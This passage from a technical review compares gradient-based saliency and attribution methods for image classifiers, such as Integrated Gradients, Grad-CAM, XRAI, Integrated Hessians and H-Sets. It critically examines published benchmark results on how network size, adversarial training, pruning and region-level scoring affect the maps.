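| LIME | 0.171 | 0.971 | 0.196 | 0.976 |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 0.956 | 0.185 | 1.000 |

With all scores included, IG was the best method and PatternLocal one of the worst. Gjølbye and colleagues argue that users look only at the strongest marks, and on those PatternLocal had the shortest distance. IG still had the smallest share outside the lesions, though that share varied greatly from scan to scan. Their claim that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods is therefore too strong. The edge filter lost its advantage on these scans because the lesions have no sharp borders.

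IG led, but it still put 89% of its score outside the lesions, and the team describes its maps as noisy, with only occasional alignment. PatternLocal had a disadvantage because it scored regions of the scan instead of single pixels and could not follow a lesion across a region's border. It also had an advantage in tuning. The team tuned each method's settings by comparing its maps with the known answer on separate images, which a user with real scans could not do. PatternLocal had several settings to tune, while IG had only the number of steps and the integration rule, not the baseline, and Vanilla Gradient had none.

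### Used by the model or related to the label

In the example with the disturbance, the dispute is over whether $x_3$ should get a score. Clark and colleagues say it should not, because an important feature must be related to the label, either in the data or through the way the data were made. They argue that people often use maps to find out what is related to an outcome, such as a disease, and that marks on unrelated features lead to false conclusions. They also distrust tests of faithfulness, citing earlier work in which one such test, used as an attribution method, gave high scores to suppressors.

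But the classifier does use $x_3$. Changing it from 3 to 0 while keeping the other inputs at 4 and −1 moves the score from 2 to −4 and changes the predicted class. The new input can occur naturally, when $s_1=4$, $s_2=-1$ and there is no disturbance. The two inputs belong to different classes and differ only in $x_3$, so a map that gives $x_3$ nothing omits the only difference between them. On this point IG's map is faithful to the model, unlike PatternLocal's. Gjølbye and colleagues nonetheless describe PatternLocal as faithful because it starts from a local model of the classifier.

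The right standard depends on what the user wants to know. A doctor looking for where a disease shows in a scan has no use for pixels that only help to correct the lighting, but a developer checking whether the classifier will fail under different lighting needs them. Clark and colleagues concede that a benchmark like theirs could lead someone to reject a method that is fit for its purpose. They also accept that a network may use only part of a planted shape, and their measure of what share of a map's score falls on the shapes does not penalize a map for highlighting only that part.

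XOR tasks make the standard harder to apply. In the example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each as unrelated to the label on their own as $x_3$ is. Similarly, a shape in the XAI-TRIS version is bright equally often in both classes. Testing each input separately for a relation to the label would therefore identify none of them as important. Clark and colleagues can include the two shapes only because they know how they made the images, and nobody has that knowledge for an ordinary photograph.

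## Experiments that change the model

If noisy maps accurately describe irregular functions, Vanilla Gradient and IG should give cleaner maps on a network that computes a smoother function. Several teams have changed the network while keeping the method fixed to see how much of the noise comes from the model.

### Larger networks

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) tested whether larger networks, which often classify better, also produce clearer maps, as they might if they formed clearer features. The eleven networks ranged from DenseNet-121, with 6.9 million parameters, to the vision transformer ViT-L/16, with 303 million. The images were greyscale: chest X-rays of COVID patients, photographs of pets, and chest X-rays with a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). Each dataset has masks showing the location of the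 infection, the animal or the lesion.

The main measure is the share of the map's $K$ highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask, where $K$ is the number of pixels in the mask. A random ranking would on average score the fraction of the image that the mask covers.

| Dataset | Random ranking | Method | DenseNet-121 | ViT-L/16 | Range over all eleven networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID | 0.181 | Vanilla Gradient | 0.283 | 0.278 | 0.247–0.296 |
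| | | IG | 0.211 | 0.214 | 0.201–0.235 |
| Pets | 0.297 | Vanilla Gradient | 0.352 | 0.320 | 0.320–0.367 |
| | | IG | 0.357 | 0.328 | 0.328–0.358 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.014 | Vanilla Gradient | 0.033 | 0.018 | 0.014–0.033 |
| | | IG | 0.032 | 0.023 | 0.018–0.032 |

ViT-L/16 has 44 times as many parameters as DenseNet-121, but it did no better on COVID and worse on the other two datasets. Depth, the suspected cause of shattered gradients, made no consistent difference either. Cedro and Chlebus ran 90 statistical comparisons of network size, covering five attribution methods and two measures, and the largest network in a family did significantly better in only 11. Vanilla Gradient beat IG on the COVID images for all eleven networks, and the two methods were close on the other datasets.

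Cedro and Chlebus describe the explanations as best on the pet photographs and the scores for collapsed lungs as near zero. The order reverses when the scores are compared with those of a random ranking. DenseNet-121's Vanilla Gradient maps scored 2.4 times the chance level on collapsed lungs and 1.2 times on pets.

Their second measure uses the signs of the scores. It averages the share of the positive score inside the mask and the share of the negative score outside it. Both methods got between 0.495 and 0.504 for every network and dataset, where random scores would get 0.5. But a map can get 0.5 without being random. If 90% of the positive score and 90% of the negative score lie inside the mask, the measure is $(0.9+0.1)/2=0.5$. Edge filters can produce this kind of mixture of positive and negative scores, so the result shows only that a score's sign is a poor guide to whether the pixel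 is on the object.

Pretraining a ResNet-50 on ImageNet raised Vanilla Gradient's rank score on pets from 0.331 to 0.367 but lowered it on COVID from 0.288 to 0.247. IG's score rose from 0.339 to 0.358 on pets and fell from 0.214 to 0.201 on COVID, but neither change was statistically significant. Pretraining also made the maps depend more on the weights. After Cedro and Chlebus randomised ten layers of the network trained from scratch, its maps still correlated with the originals at about 0.15 for Vanilla Gradient and 0.29 for IG. For the pretrained network, both correlations were below 0.01.

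Agreement with a mask does not measure how faithful a map is to the network. The networks detected collapsed lungs fairly well, with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.87, although almost none of the top-ranked pixels lay on the lesion. Cedro and Chlebus suspect that the networks rely on something else in the X-ray, such as an imaging artefact, in which case even a perfectly faithful map would score badly. Otherwise, the maps have missed the evidence, and comparing them with the masks cannot distinguish between these explanations.

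### Why adversarial training makes gradients sparse

Training can change the maps far more than size does. In the usual form of adversarial training, the program that misleads the network may change every pixel by up to a small amount $\varepsilon$. For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and a label $y$ of 1 or −1, the worst possible change moves every pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction. If the ordinary loss is $g(-y\,w^\top x)$, where $g$ is an increasing function, the network now has to minimise

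$$g\Big(\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|-y\,w^\top x\Big)$$

The new term penalises the sum of the absolute weights. Chalasani and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that training then shrinks the weights of weak features, meaning those whose values are only loosely related to the label. These weights shrink at an average rate proportional to the amount by which $\varepsilon$ exceeds the features' strength. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, for example, training would tend to shrink the weights of features of strength 0.05 but not those of strength 0.3. In these models, sparse weights also make IG's maps sparse.

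Penalising the sum of the weights' absolute values favours sparsity because the sum needed to separate two classes is smallest when all the weight is on the strongest pixel. Suppose two classes differ by 2 units of brightness at one pixel and by 1 unit at another, and their scores must differ by 1. The weights $(0.5,0)$ and $(0.4,0.2)$ both achieve this. Their absolute sums are 0.5 and 0.6, so the usual adversarial training favours the classifier that ignores the second pixel. If the attacker instead had a limit on the Euclidean length of the whole change, the penalty would be the Euclidean length of the weights. These lengths are 0.5 and 0.45, so training would favour the classifier that uses both pixels.

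A deep network is roughly linear close to a given image, so the penalty from adversarial training falls on the sum of the absolute derivatives, which are the values Vanilla Gradient displays. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. As the data and the number of hidden units grow, while $\varepsilon$ and the penalty on large weights shrink at matched rates, the trained networks (strictly, a subsequence of them) approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all classifiers with that loss, it has the smallest sum of the average absolute gradient and a measure of complexity. The theorem applies to a close relative of adversarial training and does not cover deep networks.

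The experiments suggest that the effect extends to deep networks. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ResNets trained with a larger $\varepsilon$ had sparser gradients. Lunk and colleagues measured this partly by counting derivatives below a fixed threshold. That count would also rise if the gradient shrank everywhere, but a measure that ignores overall size showed the same trend. Neither a penalty on large weights nor attacks with a Euclidean limit increased sparsity, which is what the two-pixel example predicts. Chalasani and colleagues found that in logistic regression, penalising the absolute weights made IG's maps almost as sparse as adversarial training did. In deep networks it left them much less sparse than adversarial training did, so the penalty has to act on the gradient.

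### Why the gradients also look like objects

Sparsity alone would not make the bright pixels fall on an object. Changing an image to raise a class score in an ordinary network usually produces a grainy version of the same image, whereas in an adversarially trained network the image comes to resemble the class. This resemblance is not limited to adversarial training, since Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) also found it with randomised smoothing, another way of making classifiers robust, in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that it doesn't require strong robustness either, since it appeared in networks that were trained against very small changes and were about as accurate as ordinary networks.

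According to *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), the prevailing hypothesis is that robust networks learn features closer to those of human vision. A theorem in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) gives a more specific reason. To a first approximation, a loss closely related to that of adversarial training penalises the distance between the gradient of the network's class probability and the gradient of the true class probability. Imperceptible speckle does not change what a picture shows, so the network should learn to ignore it. This explains the loss of speckle better than the appearance of objects, because most photographs show their class clearly. The true probability is therefore nearly constant around them, and the penalty just pushes the network's gradient towards zero.

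The change is more than cosmetic, as the better DiffROAR results of adversarially trained networks showed.

### Sparse maps of fragile networks

A sparse map can also reveal a weakness in the network. Earlier work had found that adversarially trained networks depend on a few pixels and fail when those pixels are disturbed. Chen, Dong and Xie (2023) followed this up in *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in $L_{\infty}$-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation*, training ResNet-18 networks on 100 ImageNet classes. Adversarial training raised the Gini index of the Vanilla Gradient map from 0.544 to 0.933. When random noise disturbed the highest-scoring pixels, the adversarially trained network misclassified around 70% of the images.

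Their remedy adds a term to adversarial training that pulls the direction of the gradient towards that of an ordinary network. At its strongest setting, the Gini index fell to 0.694. Accuracy on clean images rose from 70.7% to 72.2%, while accuracy on attacked images fell only from 33.3% to 31.2%. With this method, the error rate under noise could fall to about 10%, so the network with the less sparse map also withstood noise better.

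Chen and colleagues also computed the Gini index after adding up the scores within square blocks, which partly corrects for the index not taking position into account. The ordinary network had an index of 0.328, the adversarially trained one 0.565, and the one with the extra term 0.532. Compared with the adversarially trained network, the one with the extra term therefore spread the score over many more pixels but about the same number of regions, such as a bird's wings. This is what one would expect if a network relied on parts of objects rather than on isolated points.

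Sparsity and fragility do not always increase together. On the smaller images of CIFAR-100, adversarial training raised the Gini index from 0.530 to 0.666 but made the network more resistant to the same noise.

### Smoothing inside the network

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, tried to keep the sparsity and make the maps more stable. They placed an extra block after the network's first convolutional or residual block. It blurs each channel of the feature map $A$ with a Gaussian filter $\mathcal G_\sigma$, mixes the channels with learned weights, and adds the result to the original:

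$$A+\mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(\mathcal G_\sigma(A)\big)$$

The blur is meant to suppress rapid variation before it reaches the gradient. The theory covers a single unit $H(w^\top x)$, whose Vanilla Gradient map changes by at most the maximum curvature of $H$, times $\lVert w\rVert^2$, times the change in the image. A similar bound holds for IG. Neither bound covers a ReLU, whose slope jumps at the kink, so for ordinary classifiers the support for smoothing comes from the experiments.

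Bhusal and colleagues compared three networks, trained normally, adversarially, and adversarially with the smoothing block. They used 1,000 test images per dataset that all three networks classified correctly. ImageNette is a set of ten ImageNet classes. Output instability is the largest relative change in the map for a given change in the class scores, among nearby images with the same prediction. Faithfulness is the ROAD score. Each cell lists the results for the three networks in the order above.

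| Dataset | Method | Gini index | Output instability (lower is better) | ROAD (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Vanilla Gradient | 0.54, 0.74, 0.73 | 11.03, 13.12, 11.77 | 0.22, 0.21, 0.23 |
| | IG | 0.77, 0.83, 0.82 | 7.26, 9.19, 8.56 | 0.32, 0.31, 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vanilla Gradient | 0.49, 0.68, 0.67 | 2.33, 2.55, 2.54 | 0.20, 0.23, 0.24 |
| | IG | 0.61, 0.71, 0.71 | 4.25, 4.48, 4.36 | 0.42, 0.49, 0.49 |
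| ImageNette | Vanilla Gradient | 0.51, 0.53, 0.54 | 2.74, 2.88, 2.77 | 0.13, 0.13, 0.19 |
| | IG | 0.63, 0.66, 0.67 | 5.56, 5.60, 5.57 | 0.33, 0.40, 0.38 |

Adversarial training made every map sparser, though only slightly on ImageNette, where the attacks during training were much weaker. It also made the maps change less when the team added noise to the image, and smoothing reduced these changes further.

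Adversarial training increased output instability in all six comparisons. Smoothing reversed part of the increase, but instability was still higher than for the ordinary networks in every case. Some of these differences are tiny, and the paper gives two different values, 4.36 and 4.16, for IG on the smoothed CIFAR-10 network. The measure also puts robust networks at a disadvantage because it divides the change in the map by the change in the class scores. If a map changes by 20% while the class scores change by 0.1, the ratio is 2. If the scores change by only 0.05, the ratio is 4, although the map is no less stable. Adversarial training aims to make class scores steadier, so this effect may account for part of the apparent loss of stability.

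Larger gains in sparsity did not bring larger gains in faithfulness. On Fashion-MNIST, the Gini index of Vanilla Gradient rose by 0.20, but its ROAD score barely changed. On ImageNette, IG's Gini index rose by only 0.03 and its ROAD score by 0.07. ROAD scores from different networks are also hard to compare, because a fragile network loses accuracy quickly no matter which pixels are removed. Scoring a random pixel ranking on each network would have shown how much of the difference was due to fragility.

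Accuracy on ImageNette fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training, and to 66.6% with both adversarial training and smoothing. Part of this loss may come from the particular training set-up, since others obtained sparse or object-like gradients from weak attacks with little loss of accuracy.

Bhusal and colleagues also showed Vanilla Gradient maps of Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated their trust in the classification on a five-point scale, averaging 2.02 for standard networks, 3.08 for adversarially trained ones and 3.14 for smoothed ones. The smoothed network's map was the easiest to understand for 58% of the students. But the smoothed networks were about ten percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than the standard networks.

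### Pruned networks

Pruning removes weights from a network, which might force it to rely on fewer features. Suwal and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNette, deleted the smallest weights, reset the others to their initial values and trained again. They repeated this until 70% of the weights were gone. Accuracy stayed between 83.1% and 85.6%, a smaller gap than in the adversarial experiments.

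IG's maps were sparser than Vanilla Gradient's at every level of pruning. Light pruning made the maps sparser, and sparsity peaked at about 10% of weights removed for Vanilla Gradient and 20% for IG. The paper describes a plateau after that in its main results, but reports in its abstract and appendix that heavy pruning made the maps less sparse.

The ROAD scores followed a different pattern. Vanilla Gradient scored highest at 20% pruning. IG's score barely changed up to 20%, improved beyond 30%, and was highest at 50 to 70%, where its maps had begun to look noisy again. Choosing the pruning level by IG's Gini index would therefore have missed the networks on which IG was most faithful.

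Suwal and colleagues also examined the networks' internal features with CRAFT, a method that groups the activations from many image crops into concepts and estimates how much each one affects the output. For the class "parachute", the main concept in the unpruned network was a brightly coloured canopy against a clear sky. It stayed recognisable up to 20% pruning. From 30% onwards, the concepts increasingly mixed canopies with water and unrelated textures, and at 70% most were mixed or irrelevant. The team judged this by eye and only for one class. IG's ROAD score was nevertheless highest where the concepts were least coherent, which is possible because a map can faithfully mark the pixels behind an incoherent feature.

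These experiments show that the Gini index alone is a poor measure of quality. It can rise because a network has stopped using irrelevant speckle, or because the network has come to depend on a few vulnerable pixels. A sparser map may therefore be accurate but describe a worse classifier.

### Explaining the original network

Retraining produces a new network, and its cleaner map does not explain the old one. In the two-pixel example, the map of the adversarially trained classifier correctly gives the second pixel a score of zero, but that score would be wrong for the classifier with weights $(0.4,0.2)$, which uses both pixels.

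Real networks differ in the same way. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) compared attribution maps from CLIP, a network that matches images with text, with maps from adversarially robust versions of it. Averaging the maps over increasingly large areas left the Gini index fairly stable for the original but changed it much more for the robust versions. This suggests that the scores have a different spatial structure.

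The two networks may classify the same image differently. The accuracies that Bhusal and colleagues report for ImageNette imply that the ordinary network is right and the adversarially trained network is wrong on at least 25.5% of the test images. For those images, the adversarially trained network's map cannot explain the correct answer, because that network did not give it. A developer who wants the cleaner maps has to deploy that network and accept its errors.

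## Experiments that score regions, groups or internal features

A developer who has to explain an existing network cannot retrain it, but can score regions, groups of interacting pixels or features inside the network instead of single pixels. Single-pixel scores, including Blur IG's, mix pixels' joint effects with their individual ones. The alternatives might capture the effect of a combination of pixels in one score.

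### Summing IG over regions

In *XRAI*, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) noticed that IG's scores for single pixels were often unreliable, while sums over larger areas were more stable. They showed this with a function of two pixels that equals 1 when both have brightness 127 and takes random values of at most 0.5 elsewhere on a grid. Changing either pixel flips the prediction, but IG sometimes gives one of them a score of zero because of random values along the path, far from the input. By completeness, the two scores always add up to the whole rise in the function's value, because the two pixels are the whole image. But the sum for one region of a photograph can still depend on values along the path that are far from the input.

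XRAI turns an IG map into a ranking of regions:

1. Compute IG maps with a black and a white baseline and combine them.
2. Divide the image into segments of similar colour, using six settings from fine to coarse. Widen each segment by 5 pixels so that it includes both sides of its edges.
3. Start with an empty mask and add the segment that brings the highest total score per unit of area.
4. Repeat until the mask covers the image. Segments added earlier rank higher.

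When scores are summed over a segment, scattered positive and negative scores cancel, so speckled segments rank lower. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the IG map for "cat" had positive and negative scores on both animals, but the total was positive for the cat and negative for the dog. Kapishnikov and colleagues explain this by imagining that the cat appears first and raises the probability of "cat" to 1.0, then the dog appears and lowers it to 0.6, so the dog should score −0.4. But IG brightens both animals together. If $C$ and $D$ are the brightness of the cat and the dog, each rising from 0 to 1, and the output is $C-0.4\,CD$, IG gives the cat 0.8 and the dog −0.2. Summing over a region keeps the joint effects of its own pixels together, but IG still divides joint effects between different regions.

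In a linear model, averaging the IG maps from a black and a white baseline gives the same result as using a mid-grey baseline, so mid-grey pixels score zero. The two baselines were meant to give every pixel an equal chance, since a pixel's distances from black and white always add up to 1, but the two differences have opposite signs in IG's formula.

To test the maps, the team started with a blurred photograph and recorded the classifier's confidence and accuracy as they restored the highest-ranked areas. The table shows the areas under the resulting confidence and accuracy curves, and its last column shows how well the maps agree with outlines drawn by people. Higher scores are better on all of these measures.

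| Method | ResNet50, confidence | ResNet50, accuracy | Inception, confidence | Inception, accuracy | Outlines (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.720 | 0.727 | 0.836 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.703 | 0.724 | 0.742 |
| IG, black and white | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.601 | 0.634 | 0.729 |
| IG, black | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.576 | 0.710 |
| Vanilla Gradient | 0.521 | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.543 | not reported |
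| Edge filter | 0.473 | 0.552 | 0.403 | 0.514 | not reported |

XRAI beats the IG maps it is built from by a wide margin. Part of that margin may come from the test's horizontal axis, which measures the compressed file size of the partly restored image rather than the number of restored pixels. Kapishnikov and colleagues chose file size because counting pixels penalises connected regions. However, scattered sharp pixels on a blurred background compress badly, so using file size penalises grainy maps. Ranking the same segments at random would have shown how much of the gain came from restoring whole segments.

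XRAI assumes that the network's features follow borders between colours. Its six overlapping segmentations make the result less dependent on any one of them, but a feature that spans several colours, such as a zebra's stripes, may still be split. Adding the scores in a region can also hide a real dependence when positive and negative scores cancel. For $x_1-x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the two scores add up to zero, which is correct for removing both pixels together but hides the effect of each pixel alone.

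### How second derivatives reveal interactions

A segment can contain pixels that do not interact in the network's calculation. Second derivatives can be used to find groups of pixels that do. The mixed derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i\partial x_j$ measures how the derivative for pixel $i$ changes as pixel $j$ changes. It is zero everywhere if the two pixels contribute separately, and it equals 1 for the product $x_1x_2$. The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives.

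This fails in a ReLU network, where second derivatives are zero away from the kinks, even for the edge detector $\max(0,L-R)$, which contains an interaction. The usual remedy is to replace each ReLU with the softplus,

$$\frac1\beta\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

which rounds off the kink and approaches the ReLU as $\beta$ grows. The measured interaction then depends on the rounding. For an edge with $L-R=0.8$, the mixed derivative is −0.28 at $\beta=2$ and −0.003 at $\beta=10$.

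Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, object that rounding every unit separately has uneven effects on the network as a whole. They blur the output instead, by averaging it over Gaussian noise $\delta$ with variance $\sigma^2$ at each pixel. Averaging the Hessians of noisy copies would be useless, because every one of them is zero. But the noisy gradients that SmoothGrad averages are enough to estimate the Hessian of the blurred function:

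$$H\approx\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\delta_k\,\nabla f(x+\delta_k)^\top$$

The program then makes this matrix symmetric. In a test with two inputs, the interaction averaged 2.5 over the four quadrants around a point. SmoothHess came close to this value at all but the lowest noise levels, while the softplus version reached it only in a narrow range of $\beta$. The user still has to choose the blur level $\sigma$, but its effect is easier to interpret because it determines how far from the image the method samples.

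The larger obstacle is the memory and computation required. An image with $n$ input values has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. For Inception V1, the Hessian for a single photograph has about 22.7 billion entries, which would take up about 90 gigabytes in 32-bit precision. Each row needs its own backward pass, so computing the whole matrix takes about 150,000 passes.

### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues derive interactions by applying IG to itself. An IG score is a function of the image, so one can ask how much each pixel contributed to another pixel's score. For two different pixels, the answer is

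$$\Gamma_{ij}=(x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

A pixel's own term is whatever remains of its IG score after subtracting its interactions with all the others. This distinguishes the three functions that have the same IG map at $(1,1)$:

| Function | IG score of each pixel | Own term | Interaction with the other pixel |
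|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$ | 0.50 | 0.67 | −0.17 |

Integrated Hessians gives the interactions the right signs, but the terms it assigns to individual pixels are questionable. In the product, neither pixel has any effect alone, yet the method assigns half of the total to their individual terms. A user can therefore trust a nonzero interaction more than the size of an individual pixel's term.

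Janizek and colleagues trained a network on the XOR pattern, where IG gives both inputs zero whether both are on or both are off. Their method, Integrated Hessians, separated the two cases. With both inputs on, each input's own effect was 5.48 and its interaction with the other was −5.48. In a simulation with ten inputs, the method found the strongest interactions about as well as methods based on Shapley values, which are much slower. They applied it to text and drug combinations, and timed it on up to 500 inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 300 times as many inputs and about 90,000 times as many pairs of inputs.

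### Archipelago

*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) presents Archipelago, a method that uses neither derivatives nor individual pixels. It divides the photograph into superpixels, small segments of similar colour, and switches pairs of them between their real values and black. It computes each pair's joint effect from four outputs (with both visible, each alone and neither), once with the rest of the photograph visible and once with the rest black, then averages the squares of the two results. Fifty superpixels form only 1,225 pairs, and the method works on networks with ReLUs because it needs only the network's outputs. Archipelago then merges overlapping pairs into separate groups and scores each group by how much it raises the class score when it appears alone on black.

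Archipelago can miss interactions because it checks only two backgrounds. Suppose a network recognises an object whenever at least three of its five parts are visible. Removing any pair changes nothing if the other three parts are present, and adding any pair changes nothing if the other three are absent. Archipelago would therefore find no interactions and give every part a score of zero, although the parts together raise the class score from 0 to 1. Tsang and colleagues explicitly assume that such cases are rare. As evidence, they report that adding a third, random background changed the list of strongest interactions relatively little.

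An experiment on a ResNet152 tested whether Archipelago's group score was higher for segments that people had labelled as the predicted class than for other segments. Among the highest and lowest 10% of scores, Archipelago had an AUC of 0.919 and IG 0.786. The difference is large, but this AUC measures agreement with human labels, not faithfulness.

Janizek and colleagues object that Archipelago's final score is the total contribution of a group, not its interaction. Tsang and colleagues consider interaction strength a poor explanation. In a film review, "bad" and "awful" have a positive interaction because the second word adds little once the first is there, but a reader expects a negative score for the pair. The two scores measure different things. For example, the product, the average and the capped sum all give the pair of pixels a total of 1 but have different joint effects. A reader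 needs both scores to understand how the parts work together.

### MoXI

Two patches can each be informative and still make a poor pair because they contain the same information. *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) introduces MoXI, which accounts for this overlap by choosing patches one at a time. It starts with an empty image and adds the patch that raises the classifier's confidence most. At each later step, it adds the patch that raises confidence most in combination with those already visible. A second version starts with the full image and removes patches.

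MoXI needs at most 19,306 runs of the network to rank all 196 patches, but it would need more than a billion to rank 50,176 single pixels. Using patches makes it practical to account for combinations, but loses detail within each patch.

Sumiyasu and colleagues tested MoXI on 1,000 photographs that a small vision transformer classified correctly. When the transformer could see only the first 4% of patches MoXI chose, about eight patches, it classified 90% of the photographs correctly. Accuracy was 25% with the top patches by Shapley value and 2% with Grad-CAM's. Hiding the first 10% of patches cut accuracy to 16% for MoXI and about 79% for Grad-CAM. They did not include Integrated Gradients.

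These results are less surprising than they look, because MoXI chooses patches by almost the same measure that the test uses. They do show that a few patches can be enough for a correct classification, but this may be only because the network reacts strangely to partial images. The two versions of MoXI can also select different patches. For a photograph of a duck, the patches that restored the classification included the sea, while those whose removal destroyed it were all on the duck. Both selections can be right, since the first shows which patches are sufficient and the second which are necessary.

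The step-by-step search relies on some patch raising confidence at every stage. If confidence rises only when three parts appear together, the first two choices are arbitrary.

### H-Sets

H-Sets, which Mehrotra and colleagues published in April 2026, returns to pixels and keeps the cost down by computing only selected rows of the Hessian:

1. Segment Anything (SAM), a separately trained segmentation network, divides the photograph into regions.
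2. The pixel with the highest IG score in one of these regions becomes the seed.
3. The program computes the seed's second derivatives and adds the pixels for which they exceed a threshold of 0.5. It continues from the pixels it has just added until the set has 2,000 members (3,000 for bird photographs).
4. It drops that region and repeats the search until it has five sets.
5. To score a set, it draws random subsets, measures the slope of the class score as each subset moves away from the baseline, averages the absolute slope along IG's path and adds up the results.

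As published, the third step of H-Sets keeps only positive second derivatives. The second derivative between the two sides of an edge detector is negative, so if the detector supports the class, H-Sets would not link the bright pixel to the dark one. The fifth step doesn't isolate joint effects. For a set of two pixels at $(1,1)$, counting each subset once gives 1.71 for both the product $x_1x_2$ and the average $(x_1+x_2)/2$, so any information about interactions has to come from the search for sets. The class score rises by only 1 in each case, which contradicts the paper's claim that the scores never add up to more than the rise.

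The next table compares ROAD scores, where higher is better. The last two columns give the scores without SAM, and with SAM but a random seed instead of IG's best pixel.

| Photographs and network | IG | H-Sets | H-Sets without SAM | H-Sets with random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
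| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Birds, VGG | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Birds, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Birds, DenseNet | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Birds, MobileNet | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

H-Sets beats IG in all eight comparisons, by a lot on two of the ImageNet networks and by 0.02 to 0.05 on birds. It falls below IG in four of the eight without SAM, and also in four with random seeds. So on birds, most of the small lead depends on borders from an outside model and starting points from IG itself. A useful comparison would keep IG's scores inside the same regions and discard the rest, to isolate what the second derivatives add.

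H-Sets has Gini indices of 0.94 to 0.98 on ImageNet. Mehrotra and colleagues count this sparsity as a strength, but the settings nearly guarantee it. Five sets of 2,000 input values can cover at most 6.6% of the 150,528 in an image, so the index must be about 0.93 or more whatever the network does. H-Sets took 16 to 46 seconds per photograph, roughly 70 to 500 times as long as IG.

Relying on SAM could also make a map look sensible when the network uses irrelevant features. To check this, the team trained a digit classifier on images in which a meaningless patch indicated the correct label, and H-Sets marked the patch. This suggests that H-Sets can reveal isolated shortcuts, but a faint texture spread over the whole background would be harder to detect than a compact patch because H-Sets looks for compact sets within regions.

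### Grad-CAM and deeper layers

Inside the network, combinations of pixels already have numbers of their own. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of small images, called feature maps, and each one records how strongly one feature is present at each position. Grad-CAM computes the derivative of the class score with respect to every value in feature map $A^k$, averages these derivatives over all positions to get a weight $w_k$, and adds up the weighted maps:

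$$\text{Grad-CAM}=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k w_kA^k\Big)$$

The program then enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. This way, an edge or an ear can receive a single score that isn't divided among its pixels. The maps are smooth mainly because they have few positions before they are enlarged.

Grad-CAM usually does better than IG, as in the XRAI experiments, but it explains only the part of the network after the last convolution, while IG covers every layer. To compare them fairly, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, applied each method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. They ran the grid test on a VGG11 and a ResNet18, using four photographs per grid. In this test, the positive scores for a class should fall on the photograph of that class.

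At the input, the gradient-based methods put positive scores outside the correct photograph almost as often as inside it. At the last layer, IG and Gradient×Input did about as well as Grad-CAM, which did badly at early layers. Most of Grad-CAM's usual advantage over IG therefore comes from the layer it is applied to rather than from its formula.

For the ResNet, the agreement follows mathematically from the architecture. After its last convolution, the network only averages each feature map and takes a weighted sum, so the class score is linear in the features. This makes the positive scores from IG with a baseline of zero, Gradient×Input and Grad-CAM identical. VGG11 has more nonlinear layers after its last convolution, so the agreement there is an experimental finding.

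Because Grad-CAM averages each feature's derivatives across positions, it can mark regions that do not affect the class score. Rao and colleagues built a version of the test in which each photograph had a separate classifier, so the other photographs could not affect its class score. When they put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners, Grad-CAM marked both. If a feature has a value of 1 in both corners but a derivative of 1 in one and 0 in the other, the average derivative is 1/2, and both corners score 1/2. IG and Gradient×Input assigned no attribution to the disconnected photograph. HiResCAM, as *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes it, fixes this by multiplying each value by its own derivative before summing.

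Blurring IG's pixel map also narrows the difference between IG and Grad-CAM. On VGG11, a blur 257 pixels wide let IG at the input outperform Grad-CAM at the last layer. The rank correlation between their results rose from 0.34 to 0.80, so the two methods mostly did well on the same images. This suggests that IG's speckled map contains much of the information in Grad-CAM's smooth one. However, each photograph in the grid was only 224 pixels wide, narrower than the blur, so the test shows whether the score lies in the correct quarter of the grid, but not whether it lies on the correct part of the animal.

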